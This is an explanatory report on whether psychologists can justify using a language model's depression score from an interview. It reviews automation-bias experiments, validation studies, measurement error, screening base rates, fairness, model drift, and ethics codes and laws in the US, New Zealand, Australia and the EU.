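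A clinic could test for the problem by mixing the model's paragraph about one patient with four that it wrote about others, after removing names and other obvious clues. A colleague who has read the patient's interview then tries to pick the right paragraph. If colleagues do little better over many patients than the one in five expected from guessing, the model is writing descriptions that could apply to anyone.

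### Scoring the interview first

The psychologist can avoid anchoring on the model's 16 by writing down her own score before she sees it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this order in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) with 150 people in Spain who were not recruited for legal expertise. The participants read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from a fictitious AI system that was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. Those who saw the wrong assessment before judging were less accurate than those who judged first. Agudo and colleagues cite similar results from experiments on food choices and on predicting whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested.

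In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, delaying the AI's advice or showing it selectively made people less likely to follow wrong advice but also more likely to ignore correct advice. Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the two orders, although physicians who used the AI from the start did better on final diagnoses and next steps. Their model was at least as accurate as the physicians, so relying on it usually helped. A psychologist who doesn't know how often her model is right has more reason to score the interview herself first.

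The psychologist's own score can create a different bias. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students triage advice from a mock AI system. They trusted and accepted the advice more when it matched their initial diagnosis. This tendency can help when the psychologist is right and the model is wrong, but when both make the same mistake, the model's agreement will make her more confident in it.

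Agreement between the psychologist and the model is informative only if their judgements are independent. Suppose each decides correctly, 80% of the time, whether a patient's score is above or below 10. If their errors are unrelated, they are right in 94% of the cases where they agree (0.64 ÷ 0.68). If the model repeats her view, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case independently first, but it still seemed to draw on the physicians' answers. The psychologist should therefore keep her own estimate out of the prompt.

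She could also ask the model only for evidence, such as the passages relevant to each of the nine symptoms, and not for a score. That would remove the number she might anchor on and make the output easier to check. None of these experiments tested this arrangement, and the model could still leave out the remark about the pills.

### Warnings and examples of failure

Reminding people that a system makes mistakes helps to some extent. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), volunteers classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Those who learned that it was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad suggestions less than those who learned that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI system fail early followed it less afterwards, though a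 bad first impression can also make people reject good advice.

A warning about the particular case may be more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on reasoning than the other physicians. The ratings came from three other language models, so an error that all three shared could have received a green light. The trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light raised the scores.

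Vicente and Matute found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it. If a model regularly scores tearful patients too high, a psychologist who uses it every week might start to do the same, and her score would no longer be an independent check. She might notice this if she scored some interviews without the model and compared those scores with a colleague's.

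In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants who had been warned still made more errors with the biased AI than people who did the task without AI. People could do this task well unaided. If a psychologist already scores interviews accurately, using a model with systematic errors could make her less accurate, even when she knows it can be wrong.

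## Can evidence of validity stand in for an explanation?

Psychologists have never been able to explain every answer a person gives on a test. They trust a questionnaire mainly because researchers have compared its scores with diagnoses, other tests and later outcomes. A clinic could judge the language model in the same way, by collecting several hundred interviews with patients whose PHQ-9 totals it already knows and checking how close the model's estimates come. If they are close enough, the clinic could use the model without knowing how it arrives at them.

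### The argument from accuracy

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, defends this approach for medicine. He argues that medicine itself often fails to meet the traditional demand that an expert system, or the expert who relies on it, justify each recommendation from knowledge of the field, including causal knowledge. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing exactly why it steadies mood, and confident theories about why a treatment ought to work have often turned out wrong. When causal knowledge is this incomplete, he gives more weight to careful tests of whether something works than to an account of how it works. He would also limit each system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it. Good results for estimating depression would not justify using the same model to judge suicide risk.

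The evidence for lithium is a hard standard for language models to meet. Drug trials measure whether patients get better, and every tablet contains the same compound. Studies of language models in assessment mostly measure agreement with other scores, and a company can change its model at any time.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor is justified in believing a computer's output if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results, even if nobody can follow the process. They call this view computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability can come from tests against known answers, checks that the results survive small changes in conditions, the system's past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

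This argument is about belief, and Durán and Jongsma accept that a doctor needs more before she acts. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the argument convincing but stress the difference between believing a result and acting on it. A psychologist might have good reason to believe that 16 is roughly right and still owe the patient reasons for a decision based on it. Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, report that several critics also questioned whether reliability can replace transparency at all.

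### Formulas against clinicians

Psychology has an older version of this debate. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person. A clinician can weigh it in her head, or a clerk can enter it into a formula. In the roughly 20 studies Meehl found, the formula nearly always predicted outcomes at least as well as the clinician.

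*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 such comparisons from psychology and medicine. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly more accurate than clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly less accurate in 6% to 16%. The clinicians' experience made little difference, and clinicians did worse relative to mechanical methods when they had information from an interview.

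These results make it hard to insist that a psychologist's judgement must always be the standard. But a language model differs from the methods that did better. Grove and colleagues counted a method as mechanical if, once developed, it needed no expert judgement and always gave the same result for the same data. A model that draws tokens at random fails the second condition. Even with the random draw switched off, a hosted model can give different results for the same data because the company runs it on varying hardware.

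People could also read most of the formulas in Meehl's tradition. In 1965 Lewis Goldberg published a rule for distinguishing psychosis from neurosis with a personality questionnaire. It adds three scale scores, subtracts two others and compares the result with 45. Anyone can see which scores the rule uses, and the same scores give the same answer today as they did in 1965. A hosted language model has neither property, so although decades of evidence for formulas are a reason to test such a model, they don't show that it would outperform clinicians.

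### Readable models instead of explained ones

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that nobody has demonstrated. Her best-known example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. These three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system whose formula is secret.

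Rudin's case is strongest for data that already consist of meaningful items, such as age and the number of offences. An interview transcript is a long string of words, and a short list of rules is not enough to interpret it. Developers can still split the task. Lee, Han and Woo used a language model to extract factors and an ordinary regression to combine them, but only the combining step is as readable as Goldberg's rule.

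Some philosophers go further and argue that a readable system can be better for patients even if it is less accurate, because clinicians may make better use of it. The antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues is a reason for caution, because a readable list of influential features did not help clinicians reject bad advice.

### The patient with a newborn

Meehl illustrated the limits of formulas with a professor who goes to the cinema almost every Friday. A formula would predict that he will go this Friday too, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Meehl also warned that clinicians see such exceptions too often. If they overrule a good formula whenever a patient seems to be an exception, they lose most of its advantage.

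The patient who sleeps badly because of her newborn may be a real exception. If the 16 came from a simple points formula, the psychologist could see that the formula ignores the baby, so she would have a reason to reduce the points for poor sleep. If it came from a language model, the psychologist wouldn't know whether the model had already taken the baby into account. She should lower the score if it hadn't, but if it had, lowering the score would count the baby twice.

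Evidence that the model was accurate for hundreds of other patients can't settle this. Defenders of statistical prediction point out that every estimate about one person, including the clinician's own, relies on experience with others. But the clinician still has to judge whether this patient differs from the others in a way the model missed, and a readable formula makes that much easier. With the language model, she would have to remove mentions of the baby from the transcript and run the model again. If the score rises, the model had probably made some allowance for the baby.

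### What developers would have to test

The journal editorial *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Other Demons* argues that scores from algorithms need the same evidence of objectivity, reliability and validity as any other assessment tool. Low and colleagues find that researchers rarely provide this evidence when they work with text. They often publish a text model after comparing it only with human labels, though they would not publish a new questionnaire without a range of checks.

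They also warn that psychologists and computer scientists mean different things by "prediction". A psychologist may fit a regression to data from 200 patients and say that it predicts their depression scores, even though those same scores were used to fit it. A clinic needs to know how well the model predicts scores for people who were not in the data.

Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and García-Serna (2026), in *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, would call the 16 an "algorithmic score". They count such a score as a psychometric measure only when evidence supports its interpretation for a stated use and population. Good predictions alone aren't enough, because a model could predict PHQ-9 totals well by measuring general unhappiness, which often accompanies depression but is not the same thing.

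### A language model scores the Rorschach

One of the more thorough validation studies concerns the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in ten inkblots and a trained assessor codes their responses. In 2026, two researchers tested a language model on a single code, Morbid Content, which applies when a response describes something sad or something damaged, such as a butterfly with a broken wing. Both researchers have ties to the organisation behind the scoring system they used.

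They refined the prompt on 60 responses from one dataset and then stopped changing it. They ran GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, three times on 2,176 responses from 84 other patients. It agreed with the human assessor on about 95% of responses. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the assessors had given the code to only 9.3% of responses, so a program that never assigned it would have agreed with them 90.7% of the time.

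Kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The model assigned the code to about 10.2% of responses. Two coders who assigned it at random at these rates would both say yes to 0.9% of responses (0.093 × 0.102) and both say no to 81.4% (0.907 × 0.898), so they would agree on about 82%. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72, whereas the program that never assigned the code would get zero.

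Across the three runs, kappa was between 0.72 and 0.74. Earlier research had found 0.90 for experienced human coders and 0.81 for students, so on single responses the model did worse than students. It flagged about 80% of the responses the assessors had coded as morbid, and the assessors had coded about 70% of the responses it flagged. The researchers suggest that an assessor could save time by checking only the two to four responses the model flags for each patient, but then she would not see the morbid responses it had missed.

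Agreement on the patients' totals looked much better. The researchers measured it with an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is close to 1 when raters differ little compared with the differences between patients. The ICC was 0.94 to 0.95 between the model and the assessors, compared with 0.78 to 0.94 between human coders in four other samples. Totals agree better partly because errors cancel out. If the model misses one morbid response and wrongly flags another, the patient's total is still correct. But a psychologist who names the responses behind that total would name a wrong one, so a score can be more accurate than the reasons given for it.

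The totals also correlated with five distress scales from a self-report questionnaire, at 0.59 to 0.71 for the model and 0.54 to 0.65 for the assessors. Rorschach and self-report scores usually correlate at only about 0.08, but the researchers had chosen patients who approached both tests in a similar way, because earlier work had found strong correlations in this group. The model preserved a relationship that human coding had already shown in these patients, but the result is weak evidence of how well the totals would reflect distress in an ordinary clinic.

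The provider's content filter also initially blocked several dozen responses as inappropriate. After the researchers turned off a moderation setting, four or five responses remained unprocessed in each run, mostly because of extreme content or apparent personal details. That is a small number, but on a test for signs of damage and distress, the missing responses could be the most important ones.

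### Agreement between runs and between prompts

The Rorschach model's scores agreed even more closely between runs, with ICCs of 0.97 to 0.99, than they did with the assessors' scores. This consistency is necessary but easy to overrate, because the scores of a model that added five points to every patient's score on every run would still agree perfectly between runs.

The same caution applies to *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks* (Kleiman, 2026). In the task, people describe a drawing of a kitchen where a boy on a tipping stool reaches for cookies, and leaving out details can be a sign of dementia. Kleiman had five language models from 2024 judge which of 22 details each of 25 descriptions mentioned. Twelve of the descriptions came from people with cognitive impairment. Three people did the same scoring, then agreed on the correct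 answers with a fourth.

The models' accuracy depended on how he asked. These are the average numbers of errors per description:

| Who scored, and how | Errors out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Models, without worked examples | 1.58 |
| Models, with worked examples | 1.25 |
| Models, with examples but one question at a time | 1.72 |
| Models, with examples and the median of three runs | 1.19 |
| Human raters | 1.20 |

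The best prompts matched the human raters, but prompts that asked one question at a time were among the worst, even though that approach might seem more careful. A validation study supports the model only with the prompt that was tested, so a psychologist who rewrites the prompt can't assume the published accuracy still applies.

Kleiman also reports ICCs of 0.89 to 0.96 for the models and 0.35 for the humans. The comparison is unequal because each model's figure comes from three runs with the same prompt, whereas the human figure comes from three people with different training. The human figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.69. A fairer test would compare three different models with three people, or have one person score the same descriptions three times.

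### Typing errors and half-essays

Debelak and Ziegler (2026) show in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* how researchers can test a model's consistency without simply running it again. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model that outputs a score directly, to sort student essays into high and low quality. Their data contained 12,976 essays on eight topics.

First they split each essay in half and scored the halves separately. The two results had an association of 0.84 on essays the model had not seen before. A standard correction estimates the reliability of the whole text from that of its halves:

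2r / (1 + r) = (2 × 0.84) / 1.84 = 0.91

This would be harder to interpret for a depression interview. If the first half covers sleep and appetite and the second covers mood and guilt, a perfect scorer could give the halves quite different scores.

Debelak and Ziegler then inserted ten random letters into each essay. Such small slips should hardly affect quality, but about 9% of the altered essays dropped from a high rating to a low one. With 50 inserted letters, 22.6% dropped. The association between the old and new ratings still stayed above 0.99, because almost no essay moved in the other direction. Association measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it can miss a change that pushes nearly everyone the same way. If errors in an automatic transcription program raised every patient's depression score by three points, the correlation with the original scores would be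 perfect, but many patients would be in the wrong severity band.

In these tests, validating a score also overlaps with explaining it. Debelak and Ziegler include evidence about response processes among the sources of validity evidence. For an essay, this means asking whether the rating depends on the quality of the argument or on surface features. For the interview, a psychologist could check whether the pause marks change the score. Someone who relies on validity evidence therefore still needs to know something about how the model reaches its scores. Otherwise, a model that gives higher scores for pause marks could look accurate in a study where those marks happened to go with depression, but fail where they didn't.

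### How precise is a score of 16?

Even a well-validated score comes with some error. Suppose the clinic interviews a group of patients twice within a few days, with different interviewers, and the model scores all the transcripts. The scores have a standard deviation of 6 and a reliability of 0.84. This means that 84% of the variance comes from stable differences between patients and 16% from error. The standard error of measurement is

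6 × √(1 − 0.84) = 6 × 0.4 = 2.4

A 95% range extends 1.96 of these errors in each direction, so for a score of 16 it runs from 11.3 to 20.7. This range overlaps three severity bands: moderate (10 to 14), moderately severe (15 to 19) and severe (20 to 27). The psychologist can say with some confidence that the patient has at least moderate symptoms, but not which band she belongs in.

The range depends heavily on which reliability the clinic uses. If it runs the model twice on the same transcripts and gets a reliability of 0.98, the standard error falls to about 0.85 and the range narrows to about 14 to 18. This leaves out anything that would differ in another interview, such as the questions, the patient's mood and how much she reveals. If the clinic switches off the random draw and gets identical scores, the standard error is zero, which would wrongly imply that the model measures depression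 perfectly.

The range also assumes that the model's errors average out to zero. If the model scores patients three points too high on average, the whole range should move down by three. A questionnaire total has measurement error too. A complete trace of how the model produced 16 from this transcript would not narrow the range, because it couldn't show what the patient would have said on another day.

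### Most positive screens can be wrong

A clinic might use the model only to decide who needs a closer look, for example anyone with an estimate of 10 or more. Suppose researchers have found a sensitivity of 0.84, so the model flags 84% of people with depression, and a specificity of 0.90, so it correctly clears 90% of people without it. If a company screens 1,000 employees and 5% of them are depressed, the results would be:

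| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42 | 95 | 137 |
| Cleared | 8 | 855 | 863 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 42 of the 137 people the model flags are depressed, or 31%. A psychologist who told all 137 that a test with 90% specificity had found depression would mislead most of them. A negative result is much more reliable, since 99% of the people the model does not flag are not depressed.

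In a specialist clinic where half the patients are depressed, the same sensitivity and specificity would make 89% of positive results correct. The company therefore can't use a validation study from such a clinic to decide how to treat a positive screen. A readable test wouldn't solve this problem, because it applies equally to questionnaires. To interpret a flagged score, the psychologist needs to know how common depression is among the people she tests.

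### Accuracy for one group and not another

A model can also perform well on average but poorly for some groups. Debelak and Ziegler had no information about the students' sex, age or background, so they compared essay topics instead. On new essays, accuracy ranged from 73% for one topic to 92% for another. On the model's hardest topic, the share of essays rated as high quality was 12 percentage points higher for the model than for the human raters. A student's result therefore depended partly on the assigned topic, even though average accuracy across topics was about 84%.

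Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, tested for bias by sex and sexual orientation. They took 30 published descriptions of patients with anorexia or bulimia and wrote four versions of each, varying the sex of the patient and of the partner the patient lived with. ChatGPT-4 filled in two questionnaires three times for each version.

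The model gave men and women almost the same score for eating disorder symptoms. But it rated men's mental quality of life lower, at 12.8 compared with 15.1 for women, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better. Schnepper and colleagues know of no evidence that men with these disorders are worse off. The gap only just reached statistical significance and is slightly smaller than the three to nine points usually considered clinically important. It was about three points for patients with a partner of the other sex and about one for those with a partner of the same sex, though the study doesn't establish that these two gaps differ.

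The lack of a difference in symptom scores between men and women is not very reassuring either. ChatGPT-4 gave averages of about 5.6 on a scale that ends at 6, which left little room for a difference. Its quality-of-life scores were around 20 points below those of real patients with eating disorders. Published cases may be unusually severe, which could explain some of this gap, but if much of it is error, it would matter far more to a patient than the difference between men and women. Agreement between the three runs was only moderate, with ICCs of 0.71 and 0.56. The model is from 2023, so these figures don't describe current models, but researchers can repeat the test on any of them.

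Debelak and Ziegler describe two standards of fairness. Under separation, people with the same level of depression should get the same scores on average, whatever their group. Under sufficiency, people with the same score should have the same level of depression on average. Suppose the screening model has a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.90 for both younger and older employees, so it satisfies separation. If 5% of the older employees and 20% of the younger ones are depressed, then 31% of the older employees who screen positive are depressed, compared with 68% of the younger ones, so the model fails sufficiency. Explaining how the model works would not settle which standard matters more for the psychologist's decision.

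### When the model changes

A study's findings on accuracy, precision and fairness apply to the version of the model its researchers tested. Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues point out that a company can update a hosted model's parameters, safety filters or hidden instructions, and that any of these changes may alter scores even if the psychologist's prompt stays the same. They want strict version records, as well as rules for when a changed system needs new validation. They don't estimate how much a typical update shifts scores.

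The Rorschach researchers' early tests suggest that the shift could be large. They gave six models the same prompt and the same 60 responses, about half of which were morbid. GPT-4.1 reached a kappa of 0.72, while GPT-4.1 Nano, a smaller model from the same family, reached only 0.42 and missed half of the morbid responses. The sample was small, and these were different products, not successive updates. But a psychologist whose provider switched her from the larger model to the smaller one might see the same kind of output and not know that it had become less accurate.

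A clinic can check for drift by keeping 100 transcripts with known scores and having the model score them again after each update. Suppose the new version's scores differ from the old ones by one point on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2.4. The standard error of the average difference is then 2.4 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.24. A one-point shift is about four times the standard error, so the clinic would almost certainly notice it.

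Rare faults are much easier to miss. If the new version badly misjudges one patient in a hundred, such as people who joke about their symptoms, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 transcripts includes such a patient (0.99¹⁰⁰). The average could stay the same even if the model became dangerous for a few people.

The clinic can prevent silent updates by running its own copy of an open model, but its mix of patients can still change. If it starts seeing many more new parents, the old study may no longer show how well the model scores its patients, even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

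## What must a psychologist be able to justify, and to whom?

Even a clinic that has tested its model thoroughly will have to justify the score of 16 to people who had no part in the tests. The patient may want to know what the score means, and a licensing board may want to know why the clinic used a language model. If an insurer or employer acts on the score, European law may give the patient a right to an explanation. In a lawsuit, a judge may have to decide whether a jury should hear about the score. Most of the rules that apply in these situations require evidence that the score is sound and a person who takes responsibility for it, but few clearly require an account of how the model works.

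### The ethics code on assessment

The American Psychological Association's current ethics code dates from 2002, with amendments that took effect in 2010 and 2017. It is older than ChatGPT, but it covers automated scoring and interpretation. The APA can enforce the code's standards against its members, and so can licensing boards that have adopted the code. Six of the standards apply to the depression score.

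| Standard | What psychologists must do | In the case of the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.01 | Base opinions on information and techniques sufficient to substantiate them | Have more behind "moderately severe depression" than the model's answer |
| 9.02 | Use instruments with established validity and reliability for the people tested, or describe the limitations | Find studies of this model with similar patients, or state that there are none |
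| 9.03 | Obtain informed consent, including to the involvement of third parties | Tell the patient beforehand if a company's model will process the interview |
| 9.06 | Consider the person's situation, language and culture, even when the interpretation is automated | Ask whether the newborn baby explains the poor sleep |
| 9.09 | Choose automated services on evidence of their validity, and keep responsibility for the results | Accept the blame for a wrong score instead of passing it to the vendor |
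| 9.10 | Take reasonable steps to explain the results, whoever or whatever did the scoring | Tell the patient what 16 means |

Standard 9.10 requires the psychologist to explain the result, not the model. She can do this by telling the patient that a score of 16 suggests moderately severe symptoms, that the true score could be several points higher or lower, and that night feeds may account for some of it. She would explain a questionnaire score in much the same way. In some settings, such as court evaluations and pre-employment screening, she doesn't have to explain the results if she made this clear in advance.

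Standard 9.02 is harder to meet. Researchers have studied the PHQ-9 in many patient groups, but as a questionnaire that patients fill in. Those studies don't show that a model can infer the total score from an interview, so the psychologist can't cite them to support the score of 16. If nobody has tested the model on patients like hers, the standard still allows her to use it as long as she describes the limitations.

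The psychologist would then have trouble meeting Standard 9.01. A report that concludes "moderately severe depression" because the model returned a score of 16 has very little to substantiate it. A report that quotes the patient on her hopelessness and early waking, and gives the psychologist's own rating, would be substantiated even without the model's score. But the score adds nothing there unless there is evidence that it is accurate.

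The code also gives the patient a way to get a second opinion. Under Standard 9.04, a patient who signs a release can normally obtain her test data, which include her scores, her responses and recordings of what she said. Another psychologist could then score the same interview without the model.

### What the APA may add

The American Psychological Association has been revising its ethics code, and its December draft, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), includes several standards on AI. Psychologists would be responsible for any findings, recommendations and evaluative statements that AI contributed to their work. They would have to make reasonable efforts to establish or review validity evidence for the intended use, and to identify the system's limitations. If they used AI to gather data, they would also have to make sufficient efforts to ensure that it analysed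 the data accurately. None of the draft's AI standards requires psychologists to explain how a model reached a particular result.

The draft defines "reasonable" as the prevailing judgement of psychologists who do similar work in similar circumstances. A check that counts as reasonable today might therefore not be enough in five years, when psychologists know more about the errors these models make.

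One draft standard that doesn't mention AI could affect the depression score even more. It would require psychologists who depart from a test's standard procedure to disclose the change, give their reasons, document it and explain how it might affect the results. The standard procedure for the PHQ-9 is to ask the patient nine questions, so having a model infer the answers from an interview is an extreme departure.

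None of this is in force yet. The International Association of Applied Psychology reports that the comment period closed on 19 March 2025. According to the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025), the task force received more than 2,650 comments and expected to publish another draft for comment. The programme for the APA's August 2026 convention, *Ethics Committee Presents*, still described the revision as under way.

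In June 2025 the APA also published *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology*. It emphasises psychologists' existing duties to put patients' safety first, protect their privacy, promote equity and stay competent. A psychologist could fulfil all of these without knowing which circuit inside the model produced the 16, but she would hardly be competent if she didn't know that the model can be wrong.

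### A theoretical basis for automated scores

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last revised in 2014, come closer to requiring an explanation. The APA publishes them with two other American organisations, one for educational research and one for measurement in education. They have no legal force of their own, but they are the main professional reference on what makes a test score defensible.

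Standard 4.19 covers algorithms that score complex responses, such as essays. Developers should document what responses at each score level look like, along with the theoretical and empirical bases for using the algorithm. The empirical basis can include agreement with human scorers and evidence that the algorithm isn't biased against particular groups. The theoretical basis should link the score to what the test is meant to measure. Under the accompanying comment, developers who keep the exact scoring rules secret can describe the algorithm's general characteristics instead.

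That concession made sense for older essay-scoring programs. Their developers chose which features to score, such as vocabulary and sentence length, so they could describe those features in general terms and keep the weights secret. When a language model estimates depression from an interview, nobody has chosen the features. A developer could meet the empirical half of the standard by comparing the model's scores with clinicians' scores for many patients, but would have little to write for the theoretical half.

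A developer who splits the task can justify more of the result. Lee, Han and Woo used a language model to extract factors from the interview and a regression to combine them. They could document which factors counted and give a clinical reason for each one, even though they couldn't explain how the language model found them.

### New Zealand treats AI like a psychological test

The New Zealand Psychologists Board's *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2025) build on something psychologists already know how to do. When psychologists choose an AI tool, their obligations are similar to those they have when they choose a psychometric measure. They don't need to know in depth how developers built it, but they need sufficient knowledge of five things:

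- what the tool is for and whether it suits the situation
- how it uses data
- how accurate it is
- how it protects confidentiality and privacy
- what its developer's policies on diversity and bias are.

Psychologists should use only tools whose developers publish enough information for them to judge whether the tool meets ethical, legal and privacy standards. This could rule out using a general-purpose chatbot to score depression from an interview. Its developer may publish long reports on how well it writes code and answers science questions, but nothing on how accurate those scores are. A psychologist with only those reports would be in the same position as one who bought a depression questionnaire with no manual.

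The guidelines also state that psychologists should not delegate their services and opinions exclusively to AI, because clients expect a human to lead the service. Similarly, a patient who agrees to an operation by one surgeon doesn't expect another to perform it.

The duty to tell clients about AI depends on how much the psychologist relies on it. If she uses the tool only as an aid to her own reasoning, she may not need to mention it when obtaining consent, though the Board thinks it may be wise to while AI is still new. If she follows the tool's results more or less automatically, or bases her conclusions mainly on them, she has to tell the client. A psychologist who scores the interview herself and then looks at the tool's score of 16 might not need specific consent, but one who copies that score into the report would.

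Psychologists should be able to explain to clients how the AI system works, much as they would explain a test. They should also be able to describe its risks and benefits, such as how its accuracy compares with a human's, and say which parts of the work the human does and which the machine does. The guidelines don't require clients to understand the technology, and the Board compares this to taking medication, since few patients could explain how their tablets work. Psychologists may also need to tell clients how much experience they have with the tool. The Board cites a complaint about robot-assisted surgery, in which New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner found that the surgeon should have told the patient how little experience he had with the technology.

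A client who refuses AI should not be worse off for it. If a psychologist can't feasibly provide a service without AI, she should explain this and make reasonable efforts to refer the client to an equivalent service. The guidelines aren't binding by themselves, but a disciplinary body may use them to judge a psychologist's knowledge and competence.

### Stricter consent in Australia

The Australian Psychological Society goes further, requiring its members to get written consent that names the specific AI tool before they use one that involves client data, influences clinical decisions or contributes to client records. A patient who agreed to automatic note-taking has therefore not agreed to a depression score from the same recording. An Australian psychologist who used the score of 16 only as a second opinion would still need written consent, while a New Zealand psychologist might not have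 to mention it.

Gemma Sharp, who led the work on the guidelines, has found that clients are "almost too willing to give consent". She wants psychologists to slow the consent process down and raise the subject again later, because a client may feel differently after a week.

The Society also demands more knowledge from psychologists. As in New Zealand, they have to check the quality of the evidence for a tool and the accuracy of its outputs, but they are also responsible for understanding how specific tools work, how developers update them, and where bias or drift may occur. These guidelines apply to the Society's members. Since December 2025, all Australian psychologists have also had to follow a separate code of conduct from the Psychology Board of Australia.

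### Who requires an explanation of the model?

The clearest demand comes from *Principles for Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Psychology* (Clinton, Elgier and colleagues, 2026), which sets out ten principles for the Global Psychology Alliance, a group of psychology organisations from many countries. Under the principle on accountability, psychologists need to understand what a tool does and also "how and why it produces particular outputs".

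Clinton and colleagues can't have meant this principle strictly. Read literally, it would exclude every language model in use today, because not even the developers can meet it. Another of their principles allows tools that aren't fully transparent, as long as psychologists document the known limitations and look for technical documentation about how the tool handles data. Under a third, competence doesn't require technical expertise. The principles are also meant to support national codes, not replace them.

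| Text | Evidence psychologists or developers need | Knowledge of how the tool works |
|---|---|---|
| APA ethics code | Validity of the service, and validity and reliability for the people tested | No specific demand |
| American Psychological Association draft code | Validity for the intended use | Competence with the technology and awareness of its limitations |
| Testing standards | Research support for the scoring algorithm | A theoretical basis for the scores, at least in general terms |
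| New Zealand Psychologists Board | Accuracy and suitability for the situation | Enough for the situation, without technical depth |
| Australian Psychological Society | Quality of the research and accuracy of the outputs | How the tool works and changes, and where it may be biased |
| Clinton and colleagues | Reliability, validity and relevance for the people tested | How and why it produces particular outputs |

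The requirements in the right-hand column mostly call for general knowledge. A psychologist can learn that a language model predicts tokens, that it learned its patterns from training text and that the wording of a prompt can change its scores. Knowing this would meet the requirements in most of the texts, but it wouldn't tell her why this patient scored 16.

A psychologist who follows the strictest reading would have to give up using language models for scoring. One who follows the current APA code could use a model nobody can explain, if the evidence is good enough and she takes responsibility for the result. The second position is more consistent with how psychologists treat people's answers on tests, which they can't fully explain either. But it depends on validation studies, which are still few and narrow for most uses of language models in assessment.

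### An Illinois law that may forbid the score

In Illinois, good evidence may not be enough to justify using AI in an assessment. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, adopted in August 2025, is mainly about chatbots that offer therapy, but it also restricts what licensed professionals may let AI do when they provide therapy services. The act defines these services broadly enough to include diagnosing a person's mental health.

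Professionals may use AI to help prepare and maintain records, but they need the client's written consent if they record or transcribe a session for this purpose. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it writes. The law also prohibits them from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", even if a professional reviews the results.

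A model that reads an interview and estimates how depressed the patient is arguably detects a mental state. If the Illinois authorities read the law this way, a psychologist who used the model's score to diagnose a patient would break it, even if the model was accurate and she checked the score carefully. They could also read the law more narrowly, as a ban on systems that monitor clients' faces or voices for signs of emotion. A violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000, so she would be wise to get legal advice before relying on the narrower reading.

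### When a score decides something in Europe

In the European Union, a person's rights depend on how the score is used. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people who are subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

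These articles may apply to a psychologist even if a human signs the report, because of a 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects About Automated Decisions*, the EU's top court held that an automated credit score can itself be the decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract.

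Suppose an insurer refuses cover to anyone with a depression estimate of 15 or more in their file, and a model gives an applicant a 16. That estimate could count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though an employee writes the refusal letter. If the psychologist had reached her own score from the interview and the insurer relied on that, Article 22 would probably not apply. It is much less clear whether it applies if she only glanced at the model's estimate before signing the report, which experiments on automation bias suggest will be common. Automated decisions based on health data also normally require the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

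In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025, C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which then failed to give her meaningful information about how it had reached the result.

Under the ruling, a company can't just hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible. A clinic that ran an open model could supply both for the 16, as billions of parameters and a complete record of the run, and still not meet its obligation.

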